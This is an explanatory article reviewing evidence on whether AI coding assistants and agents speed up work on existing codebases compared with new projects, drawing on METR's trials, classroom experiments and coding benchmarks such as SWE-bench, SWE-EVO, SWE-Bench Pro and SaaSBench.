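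Estimates for tasks done without AI were also wrong, in both directions. One bug fix took 6 minutes when the maintainer had expected 20, and an infrastructure task took 90 minutes when the estimate was 60. The overrun on the test-writing task therefore doesn't show how much time AI added. METR had to pool many tasks because single ones vary so much. The reports do suggest how developers can feel faster when AI is slowing them down. Getting an agent to finish a repetitive job with as little help as possible was a kind of game, and more engaging than typing out similar code repeatedly. The tasks without AI were plain, undistracted work in familiar code.

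The maintainer had little earlier experience with agents and didn't write a context file for jsdom, because it didn't seem worth the trouble for nine tasks. The maintainer thought it would have been better to describe all nine tasks in detail, run nine agents at once, and review one agent's work while the others continued. METR's method assumed that developers worked on one task at a time, which became a problem when METR repeated the experiment.

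### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, presented the results in February and called them an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Between them they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, again with a random draw for each task. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

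| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers again mean less time, although METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread as a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes posts that present this figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, even though METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved any time.

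The change since early 2025 is more informative. If the intervals are taken at face value, the returning developers' result is about 2.3 standard errors below the first trial's, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. This suggests that AI tools went from slowing developers down to probably speeding them up in old codebases they knew well. The comparison isn't clean, because the 19% comes from all 16 developers and the −18% from the ten who came back.

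### Why the second trial probably understates the benefit

By late 2025 many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a growing share told METR that they would not do half their work without it for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to decline to take part, and the lower pay probably made this worse.

Between 30% and 50% of the participating developers surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

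An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9.6 hours each and the other two take 1 hour each. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds a time saving of 4%, when the saving across all ten is 21%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they tended to abandon the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI was too short. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how much time the first task had taken. If they counted the waiting as work, AI looked slower than it was.

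METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. The direction of this bias is well supported, but its size is unknown. METR noted that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. It also believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but this belief rests partly on conversations with participants, and such impressions can be far off, as the first trial showed.

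In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used the public data to estimate roughly how much time AI would save if the missing developers and tasks were included. Across the whole sample, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%. TFD estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This is a rough guess, and TFD stresses that it is not a real correction because nothing is known about the missing tasks. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, in order to get a large difference.

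### The new recruits' projects

The second trial hints that AI may not help more in new projects, contrary to what the Stanford matrix indicates. METR recruited the 47 new developers from a wider range of repositories, including "smaller, more greenfield, and less mature" ones, but their estimated gain was smaller than that of the returning developers, at 4% compared with 18%.

The gap between the two estimates is not enough to count against the claim. It is only about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The true effects could be equal, or the new recruits could have gained more.

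The groups also consisted of different people. METR had already trained the returning developers in Cursor, and they had practised with AI during the first trial. The 18% figure comes from only ten of them. Selection may also have been stronger in one group. If the new recruits were more likely to withhold the tasks best suited to AI, that alone would make their figure look worse.

The word "including" also doesn't specify how many of the projects were greenfield. If a quarter of the new recruits' work was on greenfield projects, and AI saved 40% of the time there but none elsewhere, the overall saving would be 10%, well within the interval for that group. So AI could have saved a lot of time on greenfield projects without this being apparent from the average.

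Neither METR's update nor TFD's reanalysis splits the tasks by the age or size of the repository. This might be worth trying, because the 57 developers had 143 repositories, or about two and a half each. Some may have worked on both an old project and a new one, which would allow a comparison within the same person. But there were fewer than six tasks per repository on average, so only a pooled estimate could have any precision, and the withheld tasks would still be missing.

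### The comparison that neither trial made

Neither trial set out to have the same developers work on existing projects and on new ones, each with and without AI. Becker and colleagues already used an equation that could handle such data, to compare subgroups of their tasks. Adapted to this question, it would be

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·New + β₃·(AI × New) + δ·log F

where New is 1 for a task in a new project and 0 for a task in an existing one. The effect of AI is e^β₁ − 1 in existing projects and e^(β₁ + β₃) − 1 in new ones. The claim that AI helps more with greenfield work amounts to saying that β₃ is negative. If AI made existing projects 19% slower and new ones 30% faster to work on, in the sense of taking 30% less time, β₃ would be about −0.53.

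Nearly every task in the first trial was in an existing codebase (New = 0), so the data can't be used to estimate β₃, the difference in AI's effect between new and existing projects. The 19% slowdown is an estimate of β₁, AI's effect in existing codebases, for one unusual group of developers.

A trial comparing new projects with existing codebases would be difficult to run. Developers can't have years of experience with a new project, so codebase maturity and developer familiarity would still change together unless some participants were also new to the old codebase. Developers would also have to submit all their tasks, including those they would hate to do without AI.

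### What METR has measured since

METR has since turned to methods that don't require people to give up AI for half their work. In a February 2026 analysis in its *Notes*, METR used 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff's Claude Code sessions to look for an upper limit on the time saved. In May it published a survey of 349 technical workers, who put the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI, though METR gave reasons to doubt a figure that high.

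In the same month, METR distinguished uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. The three can differ widely when people take on work they would never have done by hand, such as a small new program. If such projects are mostly greenfield, they could make the greenfield benefit look larger than it is.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the pace of research at a whole company. It doesn't compare existing codebases with new projects, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

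A pilot from late November, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), comes closer to the earlier trials. All participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

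Because the pilot assigns one fixed task, participants cannot hold back the work that suits AI best, and because everyone gets a model, nobody has to decline to take part to avoid working by hand. However, the pilot measures the advantage of one model over another, not the benefit of using AI at all. It also cannot compare an old codebase with a new one because it had only one task, though METR could make that comparison with the same design by adding a task on the other kind of codebase.

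## Experiments with programmers new to an existing codebase

METR's first trial did not establish how much of the slowdown was due to the developers' familiarity with their codebases. Other researchers have given people existing code they had never seen, and most of these newcomers got more done with AI.

### Undergraduates in a small web application

Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, recruited ten undergraduates at Oregon State University. All were in their third or fourth year, had done well in a web development course, and had little or no experience with AI coding assistants. They worked on a web application of 3,818 lines that other people had written.

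Each student had half an hour to add each of two features, a field for entering a distance and a selector for profile pictures. Both required students to add elements to a form, make them respond to the user, and save the data. A correct solution took 70 to 80 lines, and 13 automatic tests checked it. The instructions named the files to edit, which removed much of the searching that makes work in an existing codebase slow. Every student worked without Copilot first and with it second, and the researchers varied which feature came first. The students used Copilot in 2024, when it offered them autocomplete and a chat panel but was not yet an agent.

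The first step was the only one that every student finished. It took an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 21 without, a saving of 35%. Students passed an average of 6.3 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without. The first step had four tests, so the average student had barely got past it without Copilot and was about halfway through the second step with it.

Screen recordings show that students spent 20% of their time writing code with Copilot, down from 30% without it, and 2% on web pages, down from 14%. They spent 27% of their time writing prompts and reading the replies. Time spent reading the application's own code fell only from 27% to 22%, which could be chance. So Copilot mainly replaced typing and looking up public knowledge about web programming.

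One student felt four to five times as productive with Copilot. On average, students were about 1.5 times as fast with it on the first step. The same student thought somebody who didn't understand the codebase might even be slightly better off without Copilot, because they would have to think about where the code should go.

The fixed order favours Copilot because the students had already spent half an hour in the code by the second feature. If practice alone would have cut the time by 20%, the reduction due to Copilot would be 19% instead of 35%.

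### A repeat with a comprehension test

The same research group repeated the experiment with graduate students from an online course and added a test of how well they understood the code. An earlier version of the paper, *Comprehension-Performance Gap In Genai-Assisted Brownfield Programming* by Qiao, Hundhausen and colleagues, reported on 18 students. The current version, *Faster but Not Wiser*, has valid data from 15 and reaches the same conclusion.

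| | Undergraduates without Copilot | Undergraduates with Copilot | Graduates without Copilot | Graduates with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the first step | 21.4 | 14.0 | 21.4 | 10.5 |
| Tests passed, out of 13 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Comprehension score, out of 15 | – | – | 7.9 | 7.3 |

After each feature, the students had ten minutes to answer eight questions about the application. Seven were multiple-choice, including one on which files a developer would have to change to add a new error message to a form and one on how the application would behave without a certain block of code. For the last question, the students wrote a short explanation of how three functions work together when a user updates a profile. Two researchers marked these explanations separately and largely agreed.

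Eight students scored lower with Copilot and seven scored higher. The average was 0.6 points lower with Copilot, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59), but this doesn't establish that Copilot left comprehension unchanged. A rough calculation from the published figures, assuming a student's two scores correlate at 0.5, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 points lower with Copilot to 1.1 points higher. The data are compatible with a loss of more than a quarter of the score and also with a modest gain. Fifteen students were enough to detect a halving of the time, but too few to detect a moderate change in comprehension.

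The fixed order matters here too. By the second test the students had spent twice as long in the application, so their scores should have risen if Copilot had made no difference. Their scores didn't rise, which suggests that Copilot hindered learning, although tiredness could have had the same effect.

Ten of the 15 students said Copilot had not helped them understand the codebase. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. During the Copilot task, students who scored in the upper half looked back about 11 times at code they had just written, compared with twice for the others. Checking the code may have helped them understand it, or more able students may check more. The students had half an hour to finish a feature and had not been told to learn the codebase, so they had little reason to ask Copilot for explanations.

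The gain in speed did not depend on learning the code, then. Copilot let these students change an application they only half understood.

### A larger codebase and a chat window

An application of under 4,000 lines is tiny for brownfield work. In *ChatGPT*, a study of how people change unfamiliar code, Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026) built a larger one, a web shop of 35,000 lines in 227 files, modelled on a real open-source system. They asked ten advanced students, who had worked in industry for two and a half years on average, to repair its user registration. The repair involved five files and three external libraries. Five participants could use ChatGPT, with GPT-4o as the default model, and the other five had only the web.

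Three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, a random split would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The fastest participant worked without AI and began by tracing how a registration passes through the system. That participant finished in 29 minutes, while the fastest with ChatGPT took 48 minutes.

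The recordings, which are more informative than the success rates, show that both groups spent about two-thirds of their time trying to understand the task and the code, and about a quarter acting on a plan. For the group without AI, the share of time that faster code writing could shorten, p, was therefore at most about 0.25. Any larger saving had to come from help with understanding the system.

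ChatGPT sometimes helped participants who had a middling grasp of the system. Two of the three with ChatGPT succeeded, while all three without AI failed. In both groups, the one participant with a strong grasp succeeded and the one with a weak grasp failed. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that AI helps most when a person knows enough to guide it but not enough to do the task alone.

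Some of ChatGPT's mistakes occurred because it had access only to what participants pasted in. It advised one participant to alter an existing interface (a description of the data that a part of the program expects) because the participant had not pasted in the other interfaces. Once it had all of them, it eventually suggested the right one. An agent can find such files by itself. ChatGPT mistook another participant's snippet for code from a different layer of the system. A maintainer would probably have spotted the mistake at once, but the participant followed ChatGPT's advice and later spent an hour looking for the resulting error.

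### Professionals and a Java application

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) studied 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to an unfamiliar Java web application, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new participants, without using AI, each extended one of the first group's solutions. The data come from late 2024, when GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the editor Cursor were the most common AI tools.

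The median time in the first phase was 30.7% lower with AI. After adjustment for Java skill, the estimated time saving for habitual AI users was 55.9%, with a plausible range of 31% to 77%.

These figures come from a non-random comparison. Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already liked working with it, because they expected others to break the rules less often if they could keep their usual methods. The AI group had more Java beginners, which should have slowed it down, but it may have differed in other ways. Only about a third of those assigned to either group submitted a working solution. The times are also rough, since nearly half of participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, and the researchers mostly relied on those people's own estimates.

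The second phase was randomized and tested whether AI had made the code harder for the next person to change. People who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written without AI took 173. The difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. The two groups' code also did not differ significantly in CodeHealth, a score that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells the score.

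Borg and colleagues found no sign in this phase that AI had damaged the code, but they could have missed moderate damage. They wanted 128 people but had only 75, which was enough to reliably detect only a fairly large difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Each solution also went through only one further change, so the results are weak evidence about years of maintenance.

Participants' remarks help to explain the speed. One had 30 years of experience but had not written Java for 15 of them and had never used Spring Boot, the application's framework. This developer wrote that the task "would have taken me a lot longer" without AI, but compared the assistant to an experienced, lazy colleague who sometimes gave poor answers, and said that experience was important for noticing them. In the second phase, where nobody had AI, another developer whose Java was badly out of date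 spent 12 to 16 hours studying the technology before settling on a solution. The two had different tasks, so their times aren't comparable, but both had to catch up on technology with many public examples in the training data of any model of the time.

### Trials with new programs and with agents

In the experiments described so far, all participants changed existing code. *More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, also included programs written from scratch. Each of the 69 participants (47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professionals) did one task of each kind, one with AI and one without, in random order. The data therefore include both kinds of task with and without AI, which METR's trials could not provide.

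Each solution received a completeness score from 0 to 100, based on a checklist. The median was 84 with AI and 35 without, and the adjusted difference was 43 points. AI helped across all the tasks, including changes to existing programs. It helped most with writing a test suite from scratch, where the median rose from 42.5 to 100. The apparent time saving was less reliable and disappeared in an analysis of only the first session.

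This is weak evidence about work on existing codebases, because the existing programs were a Snake game (113 lines), a Tic Tac Toe game (112), a film service (154) and a client for a public web service (959, including its tests). A programmer can read the smaller ones in a few minutes. Martin-Lopez and colleagues also deliberately chose popular subjects, so that AI would be useful and they could look for its side effects. Their statistical model estimates a single effect of AI for all tasks and doesn't test whether it differed between new and existing programs. Others could run that test on the public data, but the result would apply only to very small programs.

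After each task, participants answered questions about the code they had just produced. The median share of correct answers was 100% without AI and 87.5% with it, so the side effect the researchers were looking for did appear.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found something similar with a coding agent. Fifty-four computer science students built a website, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that made them write or adapt the code themselves. Those with the agent did better on the website but worse on questions about their own code, and they had little advantage when they had to extend the website without the agent. The project was new, but after a single session the agent users were already partly unfamiliar with its code.

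Published measurements of how agents affect newcomers' work on a large old system are harder to find. Belcher's *AI-Assisted Coding for Software Modernisation* describes an event in Manchester where the consultancy Codurance tried something close to this. Pairs of developers worked on deliberately messy codebases in which tests covered less than 5% of the code, with one session using tools such as Claude Code and one without. Participants reported that AI sped up getting to know the code and writing the missing tests, but a group that let the tool take over could not explain the resulting design. Belcher doesn't give the number of participants or any measured results, so readers can't check these impressions, and Codurance has a commercial interest because it sells modernisation work.

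### How far the newcomers' gains carry over

These experiments make it unlikely that existing code by itself prevents large gains. The students at Oregon State used older tools than METR's developers, so better tools cannot explain why AI helped the students and not the maintainers. Familiarity with the code is the more natural explanation, because the newcomers lacked knowledge that the model could supply. To test this directly, researchers would have to give maintainers and newcomers the same tasks in the same codebase.

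Practice is unlikely to explain the whole gain in the two Copilot experiments. Martin-Lopez and colleagues varied the order and found that people scored about 9 points higher in their second session, a fifth of the effect of AI. Practice may have a larger effect when both tasks are in the same codebase, but the effect would have to be far larger to halve the time by itself.

Most of Borg's participants were professionals, and many spent several hours on the task, so the results don't come only from students or half-hour exercises. However, people who liked AI got to use it in that study, which makes it weaker support than the number of participants suggests.

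The size of the systems is a more serious limitation, although its effect could go either way. In a large codebase, a tool has more chances to miss something important, but a newcomer without AI also has far more to read, so the tool could save more time. Only the experiment on the 35,000-line web shop begins to test this, and its ten participants are too few to settle the question.

The systems also lacked much of what makes old code difficult. The researchers had built the web shop for the experiment, and the student application ran without a server or database. Neither group of students had to satisfy paying customers or cope with another team's unwritten rules. In the old payment system, an agent could explain the network library to a newcomer, but not the unwritten rule about resending charges. The experiments show that AI can help a great deal with unfamiliar code, but they hardly test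 whether it helps with old code.

Finally, a task in these experiments counted as done once it passed tests or met a checklist, whereas METR's developers also had to get their changes ready to merge. With Copilot, the undergraduates saved seven and a half minutes on the first step. If a maintainer then needed eight extra minutes to review the result or move it to the right place, the team would have lost time overall.

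## Benchmarks of building new software and changing existing software

The experiments so far measured people working with AI. In a benchmark, an agent gets a task, works alone until it stops, and a script checks the result. Benchmarks can therefore show whether agents are able to do a kind of work, but not whether people save time by using them.

### How SWE-bench works

The best-known coding benchmark tests brownfield work. It consists of 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, according to the SWE-bench website. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a task works:

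1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the project's developers fixed it.
2. The agent edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade it.
3. A script runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change has not broken anything else.
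4. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

Some of the original tasks had issue descriptions that were too vague or tests that accepted only one of several good solutions. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

The projects in SWE-bench Verified are mature and have their own conventions. One of them, scikit-learn, was also in METR's first trial. But the tasks are an easy kind of work on existing code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the human fix changed only about 17 lines on average in a sample of the tasks. Someone had also already described the problem and written tests for the solution.

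### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

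The other problem was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies, and each reproduced the human fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. While working on a task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. The hidden tests required this parameter, although the issue didn't explicitly require it.

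OpenAI stopped reporting scores after concluding that higher ones increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. Scores kept rising, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. A score of 97% on 500 tasks means 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Either many of those tasks were fairer than the engineers thought, or the model had learned what the hidden tests required.

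Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". To prevent cheating, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of the change history that contains the human fix, but neither step removes what a model memorized in training. This matters especially for work on existing software, because training may give a model something like a maintainer's familiarity with Django's later history, but not with a company's private system.

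Newer benchmarks use unpublished solutions to reduce the chance that models have already seen them. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes one called DeepSWE, with 113 newly written tasks in 91 open-source repositories. The projects never merged the reference solutions, though the surrounding code is still public.

### Changes the size of a release

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents much larger jobs in existing code. The agent receives a project at one version together with the release notes for the next, including the text of any linked issues and pull requests, and must make all the changes. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. On average, the human developers had edited 611 lines in 21 files per task. The agent's code must again pass every test, with an average of 874 tests per task.

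GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified but 21% on SWE-EVO, a drop that people often quote. GPT-5.2 dropped from 72.8% to 22.9%, and GPT-5.4 solved 25% of SWE-EVO. The SWE-EVO paper reports 25% as the best result, but its table includes higher scores. With the SWE-agent harness, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 solved 39.6% and 37.5%. With the OpenHands harness, they solved 4.2% and 8.3%. GLM-4.7 thus solved 19 tasks with one harness and 2 with the other, so a score on this benchmark can depend as much on the harness as on the model. The scores are also imprecise because the benchmark has only 48 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% runs from 15% to 39%.

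Both benchmarks use mature Python projects, and SWE-EVO takes its repositories from SWE-bench and a similar collection, so the age of the code can hardly explain the drop. The main difference is the size of the tasks. Those that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group.

All-or-nothing grading makes large jobs look especially hard. If an agent has a 72.8% chance of getting each of five independent changes right, its chance of getting all five right is

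0.728⁵ ≈ 0.20

So an agent could score about 20% even if it were no worse at any single change. But real changes in a release depend on each other, and long instructions cause additional mistakes. Over 60% of GPT-5's failures came from misreading or not following the release notes, though a smaller model classified the failures and nobody has yet checked its labels against human judgment.

Le and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, the share of the target tests that an agent fixes, which falls to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. GPT-4.1 with OpenHands solved 2.1% of the tasks and scored 4.7% on this measure. The model therefore rarely came close to solving the tasks it failed, unless it was making most of the changes and then losing all credit for breaking a single feature.

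### Public and private company code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) is the main attempt to test agents on code they cannot have memorised. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including business applications and developer tools. A typical solution changes 107 lines in four files, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code and so might discourage companies from training on it. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups. Scale Labs keeps the remaining 858 in reserve.

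When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model solved 23.3% of the public tasks. Scores since then vary with who runs the test. The best result on Scale Labs' own leaderboard is 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. Developers who use their own harnesses report higher scores. *SWE-bench Pro*, a comparison by the software vendor Morph, lists one such score, 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had some of the same flaws as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which agents and engineers found about 30% of the public tasks to be broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores, and others had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed, which raises them. Morph reports that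 Scale released a validated set of 642 public tasks in September.

Models do worse on the private code:

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 23.1% | 14.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% |

Chance alone could account for Claude Opus 4.1's five-point drop, but probably not for the other two. One possible cause is that the models had memorized public code. The startups' tasks may also be harder or have stricter tests. Scale Labs found that success rates varied widely between repositories, with every model below 10% on some and certain models above 50% on others. A different choice of 18 companies could therefore have produced a different gap.

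Muse Spark 1.1 solved half of the tasks in the private set, which shows that agents can do a good deal in code they have never seen. But people had written out the requirements for each task in enough detail to reproduce the original solution. In the old payment system, this would mean telling the agent about the rule against resending charges. The private tasks therefore test whether an agent can work in unfamiliar code much more than whether it can manage without facts that only employees know.

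Startups' code is also unlikely to resemble a bank's forty-year-old COBOL system. Morph notes that several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, do not appear on either of Scale's leaderboards, so their performance on this private code is unknown.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Passing tests is easier than getting a change accepted. METR had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review agents' solutions that had passed the hidden tests, and reported that the maintainers would not have merged many of them.

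FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, uses the stricter standard. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Introducing FrontierCode* that it aims to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a difficult issue in an open-source project. Hidden tests then check the change, and graders apply criteria written by maintainers, which cover style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour.

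Models score much lower on FrontierCode than on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The stricter grading doesn't account for all of the difference, because Cognition also chose hard issues.

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. The 20-point rise since June doesn't measure how much the models improved, because both the model and the benchmark had changed. With the top score below 50%, even the best agents often fall short of what maintainers of established projects want. A change that fails this standard can still save time, though, because a maintainer can ask for corrections.

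### Whole applications from an empty folder

Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *SaaSBench*, tested agents on demanding greenfield work. SaaS, or software as a service, means applications that customers use over the internet, such as billing systems and shared calendars. The researchers picked 30 open-source SaaS products and wrote a requirements document for each, averaging 4,363 lines. They also listed details that the requirements left ambiguous, such as what should happen when a user deletes something.

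The agent starts in an empty workspace with the necessary databases and system software already installed. It has to write the application and get it running without human help. A script then runs about 180 checks on the application, such as logging in, creating records, and trying to open pages that a user has no permission to see. A language model judges questions such as whether a page layout is reasonable. Many checks depend on earlier ones, so if logging in fails, the script skips everything that requires a login. The researchers accepted the task only after the original product had passed every check.

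The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 18.5% of all checks and scored 20.7%. The score is an average of partial scores, not the share of applications that worked. The eight models' average score was 11.6% in Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands.

Ren and colleagues examined 480 parts of the applications that two agents had built and found that most of the problems came early. In 63.5% of the parts, the software never ran stably, and in another 32.1% it was accessible but structurally incomplete. Business logic, meaning rules such as how an order turns into a bill, was the main problem in only 3.8%. An application that won't start fails nearly every check, even if much of its code is good.

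Some agents also stopped early. In OpenHands, GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of seven minutes and 36 steps when asked to build an application from thousands of lines of requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 worked for half an hour and used 12 million tokens. More steps did not always lead to a higher score, since MiniMax M2.7 took 279 and scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4.

A developer watching GPT-5.4 could have started the application, seen that it did not work, and told the agent to continue. So people could still save a lot of time on new projects despite the low scores. SaaSBench also gives an agent less freedom than many new projects would, because the agent has to reproduce the specified behaviour of an existing product, as in a port judged against an old program, and cannot choose a simpler design.

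### Why the two kinds of score cannot be subtracted

These are the best scores from the sources above, along with the scores of GPT-5.4, which was tested on three of the benchmarks. Ranges show scores from different harnesses.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Small change to existing code | 97% (Claude Opus 5) | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public, Scale's leaderboard | Larger change to existing code | 61.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) | 59.1% |
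| SWE-Bench Pro, private | Larger change to private code | 51.5% (Muse Spark 1.1) | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change that a maintainer would merge | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | – |
| SWE-EVO | All changes in a release | 39.6% (GLM-4.7) | 25% |
| SaaSBench | New application | 20.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 7.4–10.6% |

The SWE-EVO and SaaSBench results come from models of early and mid-2026 or before, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

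GPT-5.4 scored about 50 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to existing software, than on SaaSBench, which tests writing new software. Many programmers believe agents are better at writing new software, and this gap doesn't show that they are wrong, because the tests were different in other ways. A SWE-Bench Pro task is one change, while a SaaSBench task is an entire product. Only SaaSBench gives credit for partial success. The reasoning settings and harnesses also differed.

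Memorized fixes and faulty tests can make an agent's brownfield and greenfield scores differ even if it is equally good at both kinds of work. Suppose its real success rate is 60% on each. If it also remembers the fixes for a fifth of the brownfield tasks and passes all of those, its brownfield score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. If the tests for a fifth of the greenfield tasks reject every correct solution, its greenfield score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which is 20 points lower. The errors could just as well favour greenfield work, since SaaSBench's 30 model products are open source and may be in the training data too.

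These benchmarks establish only that agents working alone can make small, well-described changes to mature public code very reliably, and that they do much worse on larger jobs in both existing and new projects. Existing code therefore does not in itself prevent agents from succeeding.

None of the benchmarks in the table isolates the effect of existing code, which would require keeping the task fixed while changing the code around it. For example, agents could build the same discount calculator, from the same description and with the same hidden tests, as a separate program and inside shop systems of 10,000, 100,000 and a million lines. To test the effect of age, agents could add the calculator to an early version of a shop system and to a version from ten years later. The shop systems would have to be private, because a model might have memorized older public code better than newer code.

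## Whether agents use a codebase's own libraries and functions

Most of these benchmarks grade a change mainly by running it. An agent can therefore get full marks for working code that duplicates a function already in the repository, or uses a public library where the team requires an internal one.

### What a duplicate costs

Suppose the shop's old system has a function that rounds amounts of money. An agent adding refund emails writes ten lines of its own to do the same thing instead of calling this function. The emails show the right amounts and the tests pass, so at first the only harm is ten unnecessary lines. A year later the shop starts selling in Japan, where prices have no decimals, and a developer updates the rounding function. The checkout page is now right, but the refund emails show fractions of a yen until somebody notices the error and corrects the duplicate code.

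The risk of an incomplete fix grows with the number of copies. If a developer who fixes the original has a 20% chance of missing each copy, the fix is incomplete 20% of the time with one copy and about 67% of the time with five (1 − 0.8⁵).

Using a public library instead of an internal one can do harm sooner. For example, the shop's internal networking library might also record each payment request for the accountants. An agent that used a public library instead would leave gaps in those records, and a test with a simulated payment company would not reveal them.

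Studies from before coding agents differ on how much harm duplicated code does. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2009) found that developers very often changed one copy and not the other, and that this had caused a significant number of faults. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) found less harm. In three Java systems, 17% of the copies that were no longer identical contained faults, but the developers changed most of these copies together. They seem to have known about some of the copies, which may explain the difference. A team is less likely to know about a copy that an agent wrote and nobody read closely.

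### How RepoReuse measures reuse

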